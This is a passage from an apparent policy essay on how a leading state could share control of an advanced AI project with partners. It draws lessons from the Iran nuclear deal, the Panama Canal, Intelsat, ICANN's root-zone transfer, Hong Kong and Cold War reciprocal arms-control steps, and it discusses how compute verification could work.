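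Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, hoping that Europe would make up some of its losses. It exceeded the cap on enriched uranium in July 2019, restricted inspections in February 2021 and began enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade, that April. When Transition Day came in 2023, the Europeans cited these breaches and kept their sanctions. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

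UN sanctions could return under a clause known as snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, three weeks before Termination Day would have ended them for good. Russia and China refused to recognise their return. The United States had tried to use the clause in 2020, but most of the Council held that it could not because it had left the deal.

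| Step | Could the party undo it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Iran stored its spare centrifuges | Yes | Iran could expand again after the deal failed |
| Iran shipped out its uranium | Only by enriching more | The others gained time |
| Iran filled the Arak core with concrete | No, short of building a new core | The others kept this benefit after 2018 |
| The others released frozen money | Mostly not | Iran kept what it had already spent or moved |
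| The United States waived sanctions | Yes, within months | Iran lost most of its expected trade |

Because both sides could reverse so much, the deal was easier to sign and to leave. It also provided for inspectors to check Iran's compliance but not that of the United States. If the United States broke its commitments, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying, which could trigger snapback. Partners in an AI project could be in a similar position if inspectors verified that they had stopped training their own models while the leader gave them only access it could withdraw.

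### What inspectors can check about AI

Nuclear inspectors look for mines, large plants and radioactive material. AI inspectors would also need to know what a chip is computing, which is much harder to see from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates which agreements states could verify immediately and which after five years of serious effort.

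They find that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses what they contribute. This is encouraging for a shared project, but members could confirm only that nobody is misusing the pool, not that the leader has put its best model in. Rules on what data centres compute could not be verified in 2025 but probably could be within five years. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to verify.

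Their method for data centres has four steps:

1. A chip or a device on the network records a cryptographic fingerprint of the data used in a computation, without revealing the data.
2. The leader later sends the original data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprint and test whether the work followed the rules.
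4. Only the result of the test leaves the building.

Some leading chips already have the sealed computing this requires. Harack and colleagues say that devices placed on the network could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, much sooner than new mechanisms inside the chips. They acknowledge that the difficulty and cost of installing the network devices at scale are unknown.

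By 2026 engineers were testing parts of such a system on racks of chips. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo (2026) describes its pilot, which records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so that inspectors could repeat the computation and compare results. Another company, Lucid Computing, has invited a government-funded team to attack its test racks and publish any failures. Amodo has a reason to be optimistic because it builds this equipment, and both projects are much smaller than a frontier data centre.

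| Claim | How inspectors could check it | When | What the leader would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These are our large data centres" | Satellite images, power use, sales records and visits | Now, imperfectly | Sites and their capacity |
| "These chips are serving a model, not training one" | Network records and repeated computations | Pilots in 2026; perhaps a few years at scale | Samples of traffic, inside the neutral centre |
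| "This is the model you approved" | Sealed chips or matching fingerprints | Partly now; perhaps a few years at scale | The weights, inside the neutral centre |
| "We trained it as agreed" | Repeating parts of the training | Perhaps a few years | Code and data, inside the neutral centre |
| "We have no secret project" | Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | Now, never with certainty | Potentially a great deal about staff and military work |

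A neutral data centre reduces the loss of secrecy but is also a very attractive target for spies. Military users may insist on a delay before inspectors examine their computations. A six-month delay might protect an operation, but it could also hide six months of forbidden training.

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. A thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could reach the higher limit in about a month and the lower one in seven hours. Inspectors would therefore have to watch small data centres too, and far more sites than under Forethought's limit of 10^27.

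### An illustrative schedule for an AI project

The five stages below are illustrative and don't come from any government or published plan. Inspection comes first because every later stage depends on knowing where the chips are. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft by Scher and colleagues, similarly recommends starting with transparency and better verification, then gradually adding commitments.

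| Stage | Proof required | Leader's exposure | Partners' exposure | When the leader can no longer take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Declared chips match sales records and power use, and surprise visits find no others | Inspectors learn its sites and some of its methods | They open their own sites too | It can expel inspectors at any time, but they keep what they have learned |
| Model access | Testers find that partners are using the same model as the leader's own researchers | Partners may train models on the answers | They come to depend on a service the leader controls | Once the model runs on sealed chips abroad that need no American renewal |
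| Joint votes | Records show that the project obeyed a vote the leader lost | Partners can delay or block its plans | They invest money and may neglect their own projects | Never, while it controls the machines |
| Shared keys | Inspectors watch the project encrypt the weights and delete known backups, and partners run the model abroad | Theft, or partners who withhold consent to extract concessions | A hidden copy of the weights | Once partners can decrypt a current model without it and have the chips to run it |
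| Joint ownership | Partners' staff train a strong new model abroad, using the shared code and data | It permanently loses sole control | A secret project that overtakes the joint one | Once partners can keep building competitive models alone |

A vote that the host loses is important evidence of whether it will obey the project's decisions, because votes that go the host's way don't test this.

The leader can take back most of what matters during the first three stages, as Washington could with its waivers. The partners should therefore keep their own training programmes until the keys are shared. If they gave up these programmes at the inspection stage, they would make the largest concession when the leader had made almost none. They should also start building data centres abroad during the inspection stage, so they are ready when the keys are shared.

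The speed of the transfer also matters. In the earlier example, the gain from reneging outgrows the penalty in the third year. If each stage took a year, the partners would have only votes by then. If each took six months, the project would finish sharing the keys at the end of the second year, just before the gain exceeded the penalty.

The necessary verification may not be ready in time. If it takes five years to develop ways to verify what data centres compute, partners must either wait until the penalty no longer deters the leader or accept weaker evidence, such as chip counts and reports from their own staff inside the project. Accepting weaker evidence is probably better in the early stages. A hidden copy of the weights would do far more damage at the shared-keys stage, so governments that want such a schedule should pay for the verification equipment well before they sign anything.

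The treaty could adapt snapback to keep the schedule moving. Each stage would begin on certification unless a majority of the partners voted to delay it, so the leader would have no veto. If the leader missed a stage, it would have thirty days to catch up. After that, the partners could resume any training they had suspended, and the custodian would release the latest weights from escrow. A president who decided to leave during the voting stage could still close the data centres to the partners, but they would have a recent model and would have started building the capacity to run it.

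## Handovers of control that were promised in advance

A schedule for sharing an AI project might well outlast the leaders who signed it. Governments have promised several times to give up control of something valuable years later, or to respect limits on it after taking it over. This section compares four of these promises.

| What was at stake | Promise made | When it fell due | Leader who made it | Leader when it was kept or broken | Result |
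|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Canal | 1977 | End of 1999 | Carter | Clinton | Kept on time |
| American majority in Intelsat | 1964 | 1970 | Johnson | Nixon | Kept three years late |
| Oversight of the internet's root | 1998, repeated in 2014 | 2000, later 2015 | Clinton, then Obama | Obama | Kept in 2016 |
| Hong Kong's autonomy | 1984 | From 1997 to 2047 | Deng Xiaoping | Xi Jinping | Largely broken from 2020 |

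### The Panama Canal

The United States built the Panama Canal under a 1903 treaty that gave it control of a strip of land across Panama. Panamanians resented this, and riots in 1964 killed 23 of them and three Americans. President Carter and Panama's leader, General Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties on 7 September 1977. Under the *Panama Canal Treaty*, the United States would hand the canal to Panama at noon on 31 December 1999. The other treaty made the canal permanently neutral and open to ships of all nations, and gave the United States a lasting right to protect that neutrality.

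The Panama Canal Commission, an American government agency, ran the canal for the 20 years before the handover. Under the *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977*, its board had five Americans and four Panamanians. Panama proposed its own members, but the United States appointed them. According to Country Studies, the ratio stayed the same for as long as the commission existed, so Panama never had a majority.

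Under the Panama Canal treaty, the canal's administrator was to be American and the deputy Panamanian until the end of 1989, and the reverse after that. The treaty also required more Panamanians at every level, so that Panama could run the canal alone by the end of the transfer. By 1999, Panamanians made up well over 90% of the workforce. Panama therefore gained the ability to operate the canal long before it gained authority over it. The joint votes in Forethought's AI plan could instead give partners some authority without the ability to build a model.

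The Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than Carter needed. In a September 1977 poll, 23% of Americans supported the treaties and 50% opposed them, according to *The 1978 Panama Canal Treaties*, a history from the Council on Foreign Relations. The Senate rejected 77 amendments, most of them meant to make the neutrality treaty unacceptable to Panama. But it added an explicit right for the United States to use force to keep the canal open, and a right for American ships to go to the front of the queue in a crisis.

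The House of Representatives then had to approve the money. It rejected the first compromise bill and passed a later one only after heavy lobbying. In 1986 Panama's president, Eric Delvalle, complained that the American law implementing the treaties contradicted parts of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). If he was right, the treaties' opponents had weakened the promise without cancelling it.

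Ronald Reagan was the successor most likely to renege. He had campaigned against giving up the canal, telling audiences that "we bought it, we paid for it, it's ours". But as president he appointed Panamanians to the commission's board and left the timetable alone. In 1988 he had a good excuse to suspend the treaties, because he wanted to force out General Manuel Noriega, who controlled Panama. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), he announced that he was withdrawing trade preferences and putting a $6.5 million canal payment in escrow for the Panamanian government he recognised, but he also promised to fulfil the canal treaties faithfully.

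The timetable probably made it easier for Reagan to comply. The commission kept its American majority and American administrator throughout his eight years in office, and the final handover was more than a decade away when he left. Reneging would have gained him nothing immediately, and it would have angered most of Latin America and risked sabotage of a canal that is difficult to defend.

On 5 December 1989 his successor, George H.W. Bush, chose Fernando Manfredo, the Panamanian deputy, to become acting administrator on 1 January, citing the treaty's requirement (Fitzwater (1989)). Two weeks later Bush invaded Panama with about 24,000 troops, including 13,000 already stationed there, and removed Noriega. In a letter to Congress published by the George H.W. Bush Library, he listed protecting the integrity of the canal treaties among his aims.

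The United States could have kept the canal at that point, since its soldiers controlled the country, but Manfredo took over twelve days after the invasion began. Gilberto Guardia became the permanent administrator in September 1990. *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting* (1990) describes him as the first non-American to head a US government agency. But the treaties had not protected Panama's government from being overthrown, and Bush kept his promise to a new government that was much friendlier to Washington.

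Some Americans still wanted to change the terms. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving the Panama Canal Treaty* proposed barring the US government from spending money on the transfer unless Panama became democratic, and making the treaty conditional on the US keeping bases in Panama. The transfer went ahead without these conditions in December 1999, under Bill Clinton.

All these presidents gave up something of limited and probably declining value. Carter had decided that the canal was no longer vital to American trade or defence. The navy's largest aircraft carriers could not fit through its locks, and American ships could still use it after the handover. Sole control was therefore worth little more than guaranteed passage, and keeping it had serious drawbacks.

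The issue returned in March 2025, when President Trump told Congress that his government would be "reclaiming the Panama Canal". He objected particularly to Chinese influence there. A year later, CFR found that he had done little to carry out the threat. Panama then clashed with Beijing because it had cancelled the concession under which a subsidiary of the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison operated two ports near the canal's entrances (Panamá América's *Trump insiste en que eliminó la influencia china sobre el Canal* (2026)). On 4 December 2026, Trump said his actions had ended his adversaries' control over the canal, according to Newsroom Panama's *As for Chinese Influence Over the Panama Canal, Trump insists he Eliminated* (2026).

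Panama still runs the canal. Trump obtained a concession about ports, but retaking the canal might have required another invasion. Partners who received complete data centres and the staff to run them might be similarly protected, though Panama also had the advantage of having the canal on its territory all along.

### Intelsat

The United States had a large lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global system alone. It chose to share one, partly to win influence in developing countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to create Intelsat. The agreements made COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up, the system's manager.

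Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, based on expected use, and could never have less than 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement.

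Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5% between them, leaving the Europeans with 31.4%. If the Europeans voted together, they could therefore block a budget for 60 days. After that, the United States could pass it with the votes of the other three. This is a weaker safeguard than the separate consent of founders in Forethought's AI plan, although in practice Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously.

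In return for accepting these terms, the Europeans got a promise to negotiate permanent ones. The agreements required a report on the options and then a conference, which the United States had to convene. The target date for the new terms to take effect was January 1970. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would let the Europeans bargain for more later.

American negotiators wanted to prolong the interim period as far as they could. The interim terms applied until new agreements came into force, so delay suited the United States. The report arrived on time in December 1968 and the conference opened two months later, but the members did not agree on a text until May 1971, and the new agreements came into force only in February 1973.

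The United States eventually gave up its dominance. The definitive agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the country used, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also let members set up regional systems under an agreed procedure. Each country's share of the investment followed its use of the system, and by the late 1990s the American share had fallen to about a fifth.

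No American president seems to have tried to abandon the promise altogether. The United States still needed other countries to operate ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. The country also lost little military advantage by sharing, because its armed forces had their own satellites.

The United States was losing its advantage in satellites, though the business's rapid growth might have tempted it to keep control. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, France and Germany launched a regional one in 1974, and Europe had its own rocket by 1979. If the United States had refused to share power, its partners would have had more reason to build a competing system and would soon have been able to.

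With AI, the country that promises to hand over control may grow stronger before the handover is due. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance grows. A promise to renegotiate the terms of an AI project after AGI would then come due when the other partners were weakest.

### Oversight of the internet's root

The internet's root zone is the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk. ICANN handled changes to the list under a contract with the US government, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had to authorise them. The government had said in 1998 that this role would be temporary, and hoped to end it by 2000, but it was still authorising changes in 2014.

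On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it would give up the role if ICANN could produce an acceptable plan. The plan needed broad support from internet users and organisations. It also had to strengthen joint governance by companies, engineers, governments and civil society, keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of users of ICANN's services, and keep the internet open. NTIA would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental body, such as the United Nations, in charge.

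The participants took two years to design a replacement. ICANN would oversee a new subsidiary that performed the technical work, and a body representing ICANN's communities could reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors. Governments would continue to advise ICANN, but its board could reject even their unanimous advice with a 60% vote. NTIA approved the plan in June 2016.

*Internet Governance and the Domain Name System* (Kruger, 2016) lists the attempts by opponents in Congress to stop or delay the transfer since its announcement. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress at least 30 legislative days to review the plan, but the bill never became law. Congress did ban NTIA from spending money during the 2016 fiscal year on giving up its role. Senator Ted Cruz then introduced a bill that would have prohibited the transfer unless Congress expressly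 authorised it.

The opponents had until the end of September 2016, when the spending ban and NTIA's contract with ICANN both expired. Fortune (2016) reports that Cruz called the plan a "giveaway to Russia" and tried to extend the ban through a bill that funded the whole government. The Obama administration replied that delay would damage American credibility in negotiations over internet standards. Congress passed the funding bill without the ban, and the president signed it on 29 September.

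Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada had sued the day before. On 30 September a federal judge refused to issue an emergency order (UPI (2016)). The contract expired at midnight, and the transfer took effect on 1 October.

The opponents were at a disadvantage because the transfer would happen automatically unless they won a vote or a court order. If the law had required Congress to approve it, as Cruz wanted, they could have stopped it by doing nothing. The Panama Canal Treaty worked similarly, since American rights to run the canal ended on a fixed date. An AI treaty could give partners a licence for chips or access to a model on a set day without another vote in Washington, provided no American official had to act to complete the transfer.

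The Obama administration made the 2014 promise and kept it before a new president took office. In 2018, under Trump, the government asked the public whether to reverse the transfer. *US asks if it should take back control over ICANN* (Murphy, 2018) reports that NTIA's new head, David Redl, had told Congress he was interested in finding a way to do so. Cruz was probably the source of the question, since the Internet Governance Project credits him with forcing NTIA to ask it.

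The Internet Architecture Board (2018), which helps oversee internet standards, compared reversing the handover to trying to "un-pop a balloon". ICANN had transferred trademarks and the iana.org domain to a trust whose rules forbade their return. The engineers and network operators who relied on ICANN cooperated voluntarily, so they could ignore an organisation that Washington took over. The board warned that rival groups might then set up competing lists and split the internet.

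The government did not reverse the transfer, though Trump's return to office revived the possibility. In 2026 Palage, a lawyer who has worked with ICANN for over 25 years, warned that a confrontation could lead to an executive order reclaiming the function.

So far this promise has been fairly easy to keep because the United States gave up little. The Internet Architecture Board regards the work as essentially clerical, and its value to the American government was not rising much. ICANN stayed in California and still holds its root-key ceremonies in the United States. NTIA had made sure that no rival government would gain control. Partners in an AI project could not offer Washington the same reassurance, because they would be asking for powers they could use against it.

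### Hong Kong after 1997

Britain handed Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997, as the two governments had agreed in the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984. In return, China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy, except in foreign affairs and defence, and promised that its rights, freedoms and way of life would stay the same for 50 years. China was supposed to keep its promises until 2047, although Britain had completed its part of the exchange in a single day.

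At first China largely kept the promise. When Hong Kong's government proposed a national security law in 2003, about half a million people marched against it, and the government withdrew the bill. But Beijing gradually became less tolerant of opposition. In 2014 it ruled that voters could choose their chief executive only from candidates approved by a committee its supporters controlled, which led to weeks of street protests. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the Joint Declaration a historical document with no practical significance.

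Huge protests followed in 2019, some of them violent. On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law without a vote in Hong Kong's own legislature. The authorities used it to arrest opposition politicians, activists and journalists. In 2021 Beijing required election candidates to pass a loyalty check and reduced the directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the Joint Declaration. China denies this and says the law restored order.

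Britain had almost no means of enforcing the agreement. It had no troops in Hong Kong, no court with authority over the dispute, and nothing left to withhold. It offered a path to citizenship to nearly three million people with a special British nationality status. The United States ended Hong Kong's preferential trade treatment and imposed sanctions on officials. These measures did not lead Beijing to repeal the security law.

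Hong Kong had also become less important to China's economy. Its output was about 18% of mainland China's in 1997, but little more than 2% in 2020. Beijing therefore had less to lose if breaking its promises frightened away foreign businesses, even though the city was still a valuable financial centre. China's leaders had also come to see political control there as more important, so they had more to gain from reneging.

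China has kept many of the promises that also benefit it. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs territory and low taxes, and commercial disputes still go to common-law courts. In an AI agreement, a leading state might likewise keep paying partners their share of the profits after it stops letting them vote.

The partners could end up in Britain's position if they closed their own AI projects at signing and relied on the leading state to keep sharing for decades. The leading state could end up there too if it handed over a model's weights and relied on partners not to remove the safeguards. The United States was better protected after it gave up the Panama Canal, because its navy could still enforce the neutrality treaty. A side that completes its part of an exchange early needs comparable power over the other side for as long as the remaining promises matter.

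### How far these cases apply to AI

Four cases are too few to show how often governments keep such promises. The sample is also selective, because people are more likely to remember transfers that happened than offers that leaders dropped before anyone relied on them. The United States made three of the four promises, so the results may reflect its conduct between 1964 and 2016 more than that of governments in general. Its partners in 2026 would also weigh its recent treaty withdrawals.

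In all three cases where governments kept their promises, the country giving up control also had no growing advantage over the others when the promise fell due. The canal mattered less than it once had, other countries were catching up in satellites, and the internet role brought the US government little power. China, by contrast, had become far stronger relative to both Britain and Hong Kong. This fits Powell's argument that a side growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour terms it accepted when weaker, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

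None of these assets would have given its holder a decisive advantage over every other country. The atomic bomb came closer, and the United States ended its wartime partnership with Britain on the bomb within a year of the war's end, while it still had a monopoly. A president deciding whether to share AGI might be similarly tempted to keep it, so Reagan's willingness to keep a canal treaty in place is weak evidence about what that president would do.

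## Small reciprocal steps

A leading state can start to share control before it has a treaty. It could make a small concession on its own, invite other countries to respond with one of theirs, and go further if they do. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this several times during the Cold War, and twice the other side responded within ten days. The method suits governments that would both gain from a deal but don't yet trust each other enough to sign one.

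### Osgood's six rules

The psychologist Charles Osgood devised the best-known version. He argued that the superpowers already reacted to each other's military moves, so they might react to friendly ones too, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a student newspaper's account of a talk he gave at Harvard. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his six rules. The side that starts should:

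1. Increase the risk it takes only as the opponent reciprocates, which means starting small.
2. Vary the field and the place. The steps can be cultural, scientific, economic, political or legal as well as military, so an opponent who can't respond in one field may do so in another.
3. Keep the opponent from predicting the next step before the announcement, which leaves less time to plan how to exploit it.
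4. Be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon see through a trick.
5. Announce each step publicly beforehand as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form.
6. Continue for a considerable time, even if no answer comes or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.

If the opponent stays silent, the initiator keeps making small concessions but doesn't move on to large ones. Osgood also wanted the United States to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. Sarah Bidgood, who has proposed reviving GRIT for nuclear talks with Russia, notes that Osgood's later list of ten criteria, published in 1980, put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defected.

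People often confuse GRIT with tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates once and then copies whatever the other side does. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) distinguishes both from a conditional offer, in which one side promises to act only if the other takes a specified step. The table also includes negotiated schedules like the one Iran accepted in 2015.

| | GRIT | Tit-for-tat | Conditional offer | Negotiated schedule |
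|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | A concession with a public invitation | A concession without an invitation | A promise to act if the other side does | A signed agreement |
| Who chooses the response | The other side | The other side | The initiator | Both sides, in advance |
| If no response comes | The initiator takes more small steps | The initiator takes no more steps | The initiator withdraws the offer | The schedule stops, or a penalty follows |
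| If the other side takes advantage | The initiator probably retaliates | The initiator retaliates | The initiator withdraws or retaliates | The agreed penalty follows |

Osgood designed GRIT to break waiting games like the one Bessent described, in which the United States cannot pause AI development because China will not. A president following GRIT might publish the locations of America's largest data centres and invite China to respond however it liked, perhaps by easing its rare earth controls. A month later, the president might admit Chinese researchers to a safety laboratory, whether or not China had responded.

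### Laboratory tests

Psychologists tested GRIT with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players scores more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if neither does. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds against a programmed opponent that they were meant to believe was a person. The GRIT opponent stated its general intentions, announced its choices and retaliated somewhat against exploitation. The other programmed opponents made deceitful announcements, played tit-for-tat in silence, or cooperated half the time.

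GRIT drew the most cooperation from groups as well as individuals, which is encouraging because governments make decisions in groups. Its advantage disappeared towards the end, when all four opponents were cooperating in every round without announcing it. GRIT may therefore be most useful for starting cooperation.

GRIT also worked on competitive people. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 players into cooperators and competitors. Each faced a programmed opponent that cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation for the next ten. Both kinds of player responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

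The wording of an announcement also mattered. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) gave some of their 48 players a note that amounted to "If you cooperate, I will". Others received a note promising to cooperate because doing so would earn both players the most points. Both notes drew more cooperation than no note, but the unconditional promise drew more than the conditional one, especially in the last ten rounds.

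These results do not mean that an initiator should tolerate exploitation. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women could impose ten-point penalties on an opponent who could retaliate. The opponent then began making honest promises to cooperate. At first, players who had lost ten points in retaliation responded better than those who had lost five or twenty. The difference later faded, presumably because the opponent had stopped punishing players who exploited it.

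In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) told 80 players that their game represented an arms race and gave them six choices in each round instead of two. GRIT again drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, especially when the opponent explained itself, but players also took advantage of it more often. Explanations reduced players' deception, but GRIT was still less safe than tit-for-tat.

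Together these experiments are fairly good evidence that announcing a friendly policy helps. But the players risked points in a short game, and nobody's advantage grew from one round to the next, so the results are poor evidence about how a leader would decide whether to give up control of AGI.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of Kennedy's announcement, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, and that summer they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

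The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a real-world trial of ideas like Osgood's. In his account, quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, it stalled that autumn partly because it was succeeding. The Soviets had begun to offer their own initiatives, so Washington had to keep responding or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected more and more bitterly, public hopes were high, and an election year was approaching. A president who began to share AI could face similar complaints from allies and lose control of the pace.

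It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Harvard's Belfer Center describes him as familiar with the book. Bidgood found the book listed twice in Kennedy's papers, but neither entry shows that Kennedy read it, and one is for a copy sent in by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

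The Soviet response also has other explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and they had been discussing a test ban for years. Bunn and Holloway class Kennedy's halt to testing as a conditional offer, because it depended on Soviet restraint. They believe secret talks preceded every successful conditional step taken in the 1960s after the Cuban crisis. Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, similarly reports informal consultations before each announcement. Khrushchev spoke of "a policy of reciprocal example", but he usually had some idea beforehand of what the United States would do.

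The exchange continued after Kennedy's death. The two sides limited military budgets, cut planned production of bomb material and withdrew about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from Germany. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, the United States escalated the war in Vietnam, and the exchange ended. Neither government had made a legal promise to continue it.

Bunn and Holloway count nine main cases between 1953 and 1992, of which five were conditional offers, three resembled GRIT and one was tit-for-tat. They conclude that conditional offers were best at producing a response. This seems to contradict the laboratory finding that unconditional promises work better, but leaders have to answer to critics at home, who find it harder to attack a concession that the rival must match. Leaders also made conditional offers more often, so we would expect those offers to produce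 more of the successes.

A rival's legislature may reciprocate even when its leader does not. In 1983 the Soviet Union promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and Gorbachev later prolonged its halt on testing them. The Reagan administration responded with a test of its own in 1985. Congress then cut off funds for further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviets continued to refrain from testing, and similar restrictions lasted until 1995.

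### Gestures that cost something

Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. The Eisenhower administration dismissed this as propaganda. It believed that the cuts were forced by economic problems and hardly mattered in an age of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles also made the cuts less convincing. When Kennedy increased American forces during the 1961 Berlin crisis, Khrushchev abandoned the latest cuts.

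In December 1988, Gorbachev got a much larger response when he announced a reduction of 500,000 men, even though this cut was much smaller. He promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, more than NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the threat of a surprise attack on Western Europe would end if the Soviets kept this promise. NATO made concessions on aircraft the following May, and it also gave up a new short-range nuclear missile.

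The political scientist Andrew Kydd offered an explanation in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which uses the end of the Cold War as its main case. A gesture builds trust if a trustworthy government would make it and an untrustworthy one probably would not. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* defines a trustworthy state as one whose best response to cooperation is to cooperate in return. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted those 5,000 tanks, but it could have spared many of Khrushchev's two million men.

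For example, suppose partners think there is a 50% chance that the leading state is trustworthy. If it publishes some safety research, which every trustworthy leader and 90% of untrustworthy ones would do, the partners should raise their estimate only to 53%. If it instead lets inspectors into every large data centre, which every trustworthy leader but only 20% of untrustworthy ones would do, they should raise it to 83%.

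GRIT's small first steps are safe for the initiator, but a leader planning to renege may take them too. If persuading partners to close their own AI projects is worth 50 to such a leader, it would willingly give up 10 first. A gesture shows trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy leader would have to give up more than it hopes to gain from being trusted, while a trustworthy leader would give up less than cooperation is worth to it.

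Reassuring a rival may not always require a sacrifice. In the model from *Arms Races and Negotiations*, even a tiny chance that a rival will arm no matter what can start an arms race, because each side arms for fear that the other will. But if such rivals are rare enough, talks alone can make a race very unlikely. Partners in an AI project can't safely assume that such rivals are rare, because a large enough lead might make even an ordinary leader want sole control no matter what the other partners did.

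A leader who makes a gesture can also lose too much support at home. Soviet generals complained that NATO had not cut its naval forces, where its lead was greatest. Many conservatives who thought Gorbachev had sacrificed Soviet security supported the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after the Soviet coup failed, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others. Bush invited the Soviet Union to respond but did not make the withdrawals conditional on a response.

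Gorbachev responded eight days later with withdrawals that went further and eventually covered more than 10,000 weapons. Each side also took its strategic bombers and some long-range missiles off alert. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons from service, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals until then. They did so without a treaty, a Senate vote or any inspections.

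This episode is weaker evidence for GRIT than it seems, because the two governments had an unusual reason to hurry. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments feared that new governments in its republics might seize the weapons there. Moscow had already begun to remove them. Both countries were therefore giving up weapons they were glad to move. Gorbachev's earlier troop cuts and years of negotiation had also already built most of the trust.

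In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early attribute the American decision to Bush's personal willingness to take risks. They find that prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks when they believe they face a loss, fits the case better than the other theories they tested. If they are right, a more cautious president in the same position might not have made the offer.

These promises have no legal force, and nobody can be sure that both sides have kept them. Bunn and Holloway warn that later leaders may not feel bound by reciprocal steps unless a treaty follows. Still, a president who would struggle to get an AI treaty through the Senate could start with such steps on his own authority.

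### Starting small

Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Either might cheat once the other had paid. If they divide the money into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one payment.

The economist Joel Watson turned this idea into a formal theory around 2000. In his models, neither partner knows whether the other wants a lasting relationship or a chance to cheat. They begin with low stakes and raise them gradually. Cheats tend to reveal themselves early, when they can do little damage, and partners who want a lasting relationship go on to cooperate fully.

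But the stakes must not rise too fast. Someone who values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's gains more by waiting to cheat if the prize grows by more than about 11% a year, unless the other side might cheat first. Bidgood cites a similar objection to GRIT from Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between states. Wheeler argues that GRIT cannot guarantee that a government which proves trustworthy on small matters will remain so when the stakes and temptation are higher.

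### A handover in ten steps

A simple example shows when small steps can succeed where a single large one fails. The leader values sole control at 100. Its partners' cooperation, such as money and chip supplies, is worth 8 to it in each period, and it counts each period at 0.9 of the one before. Cooperation that never ends is therefore worth:

8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 80

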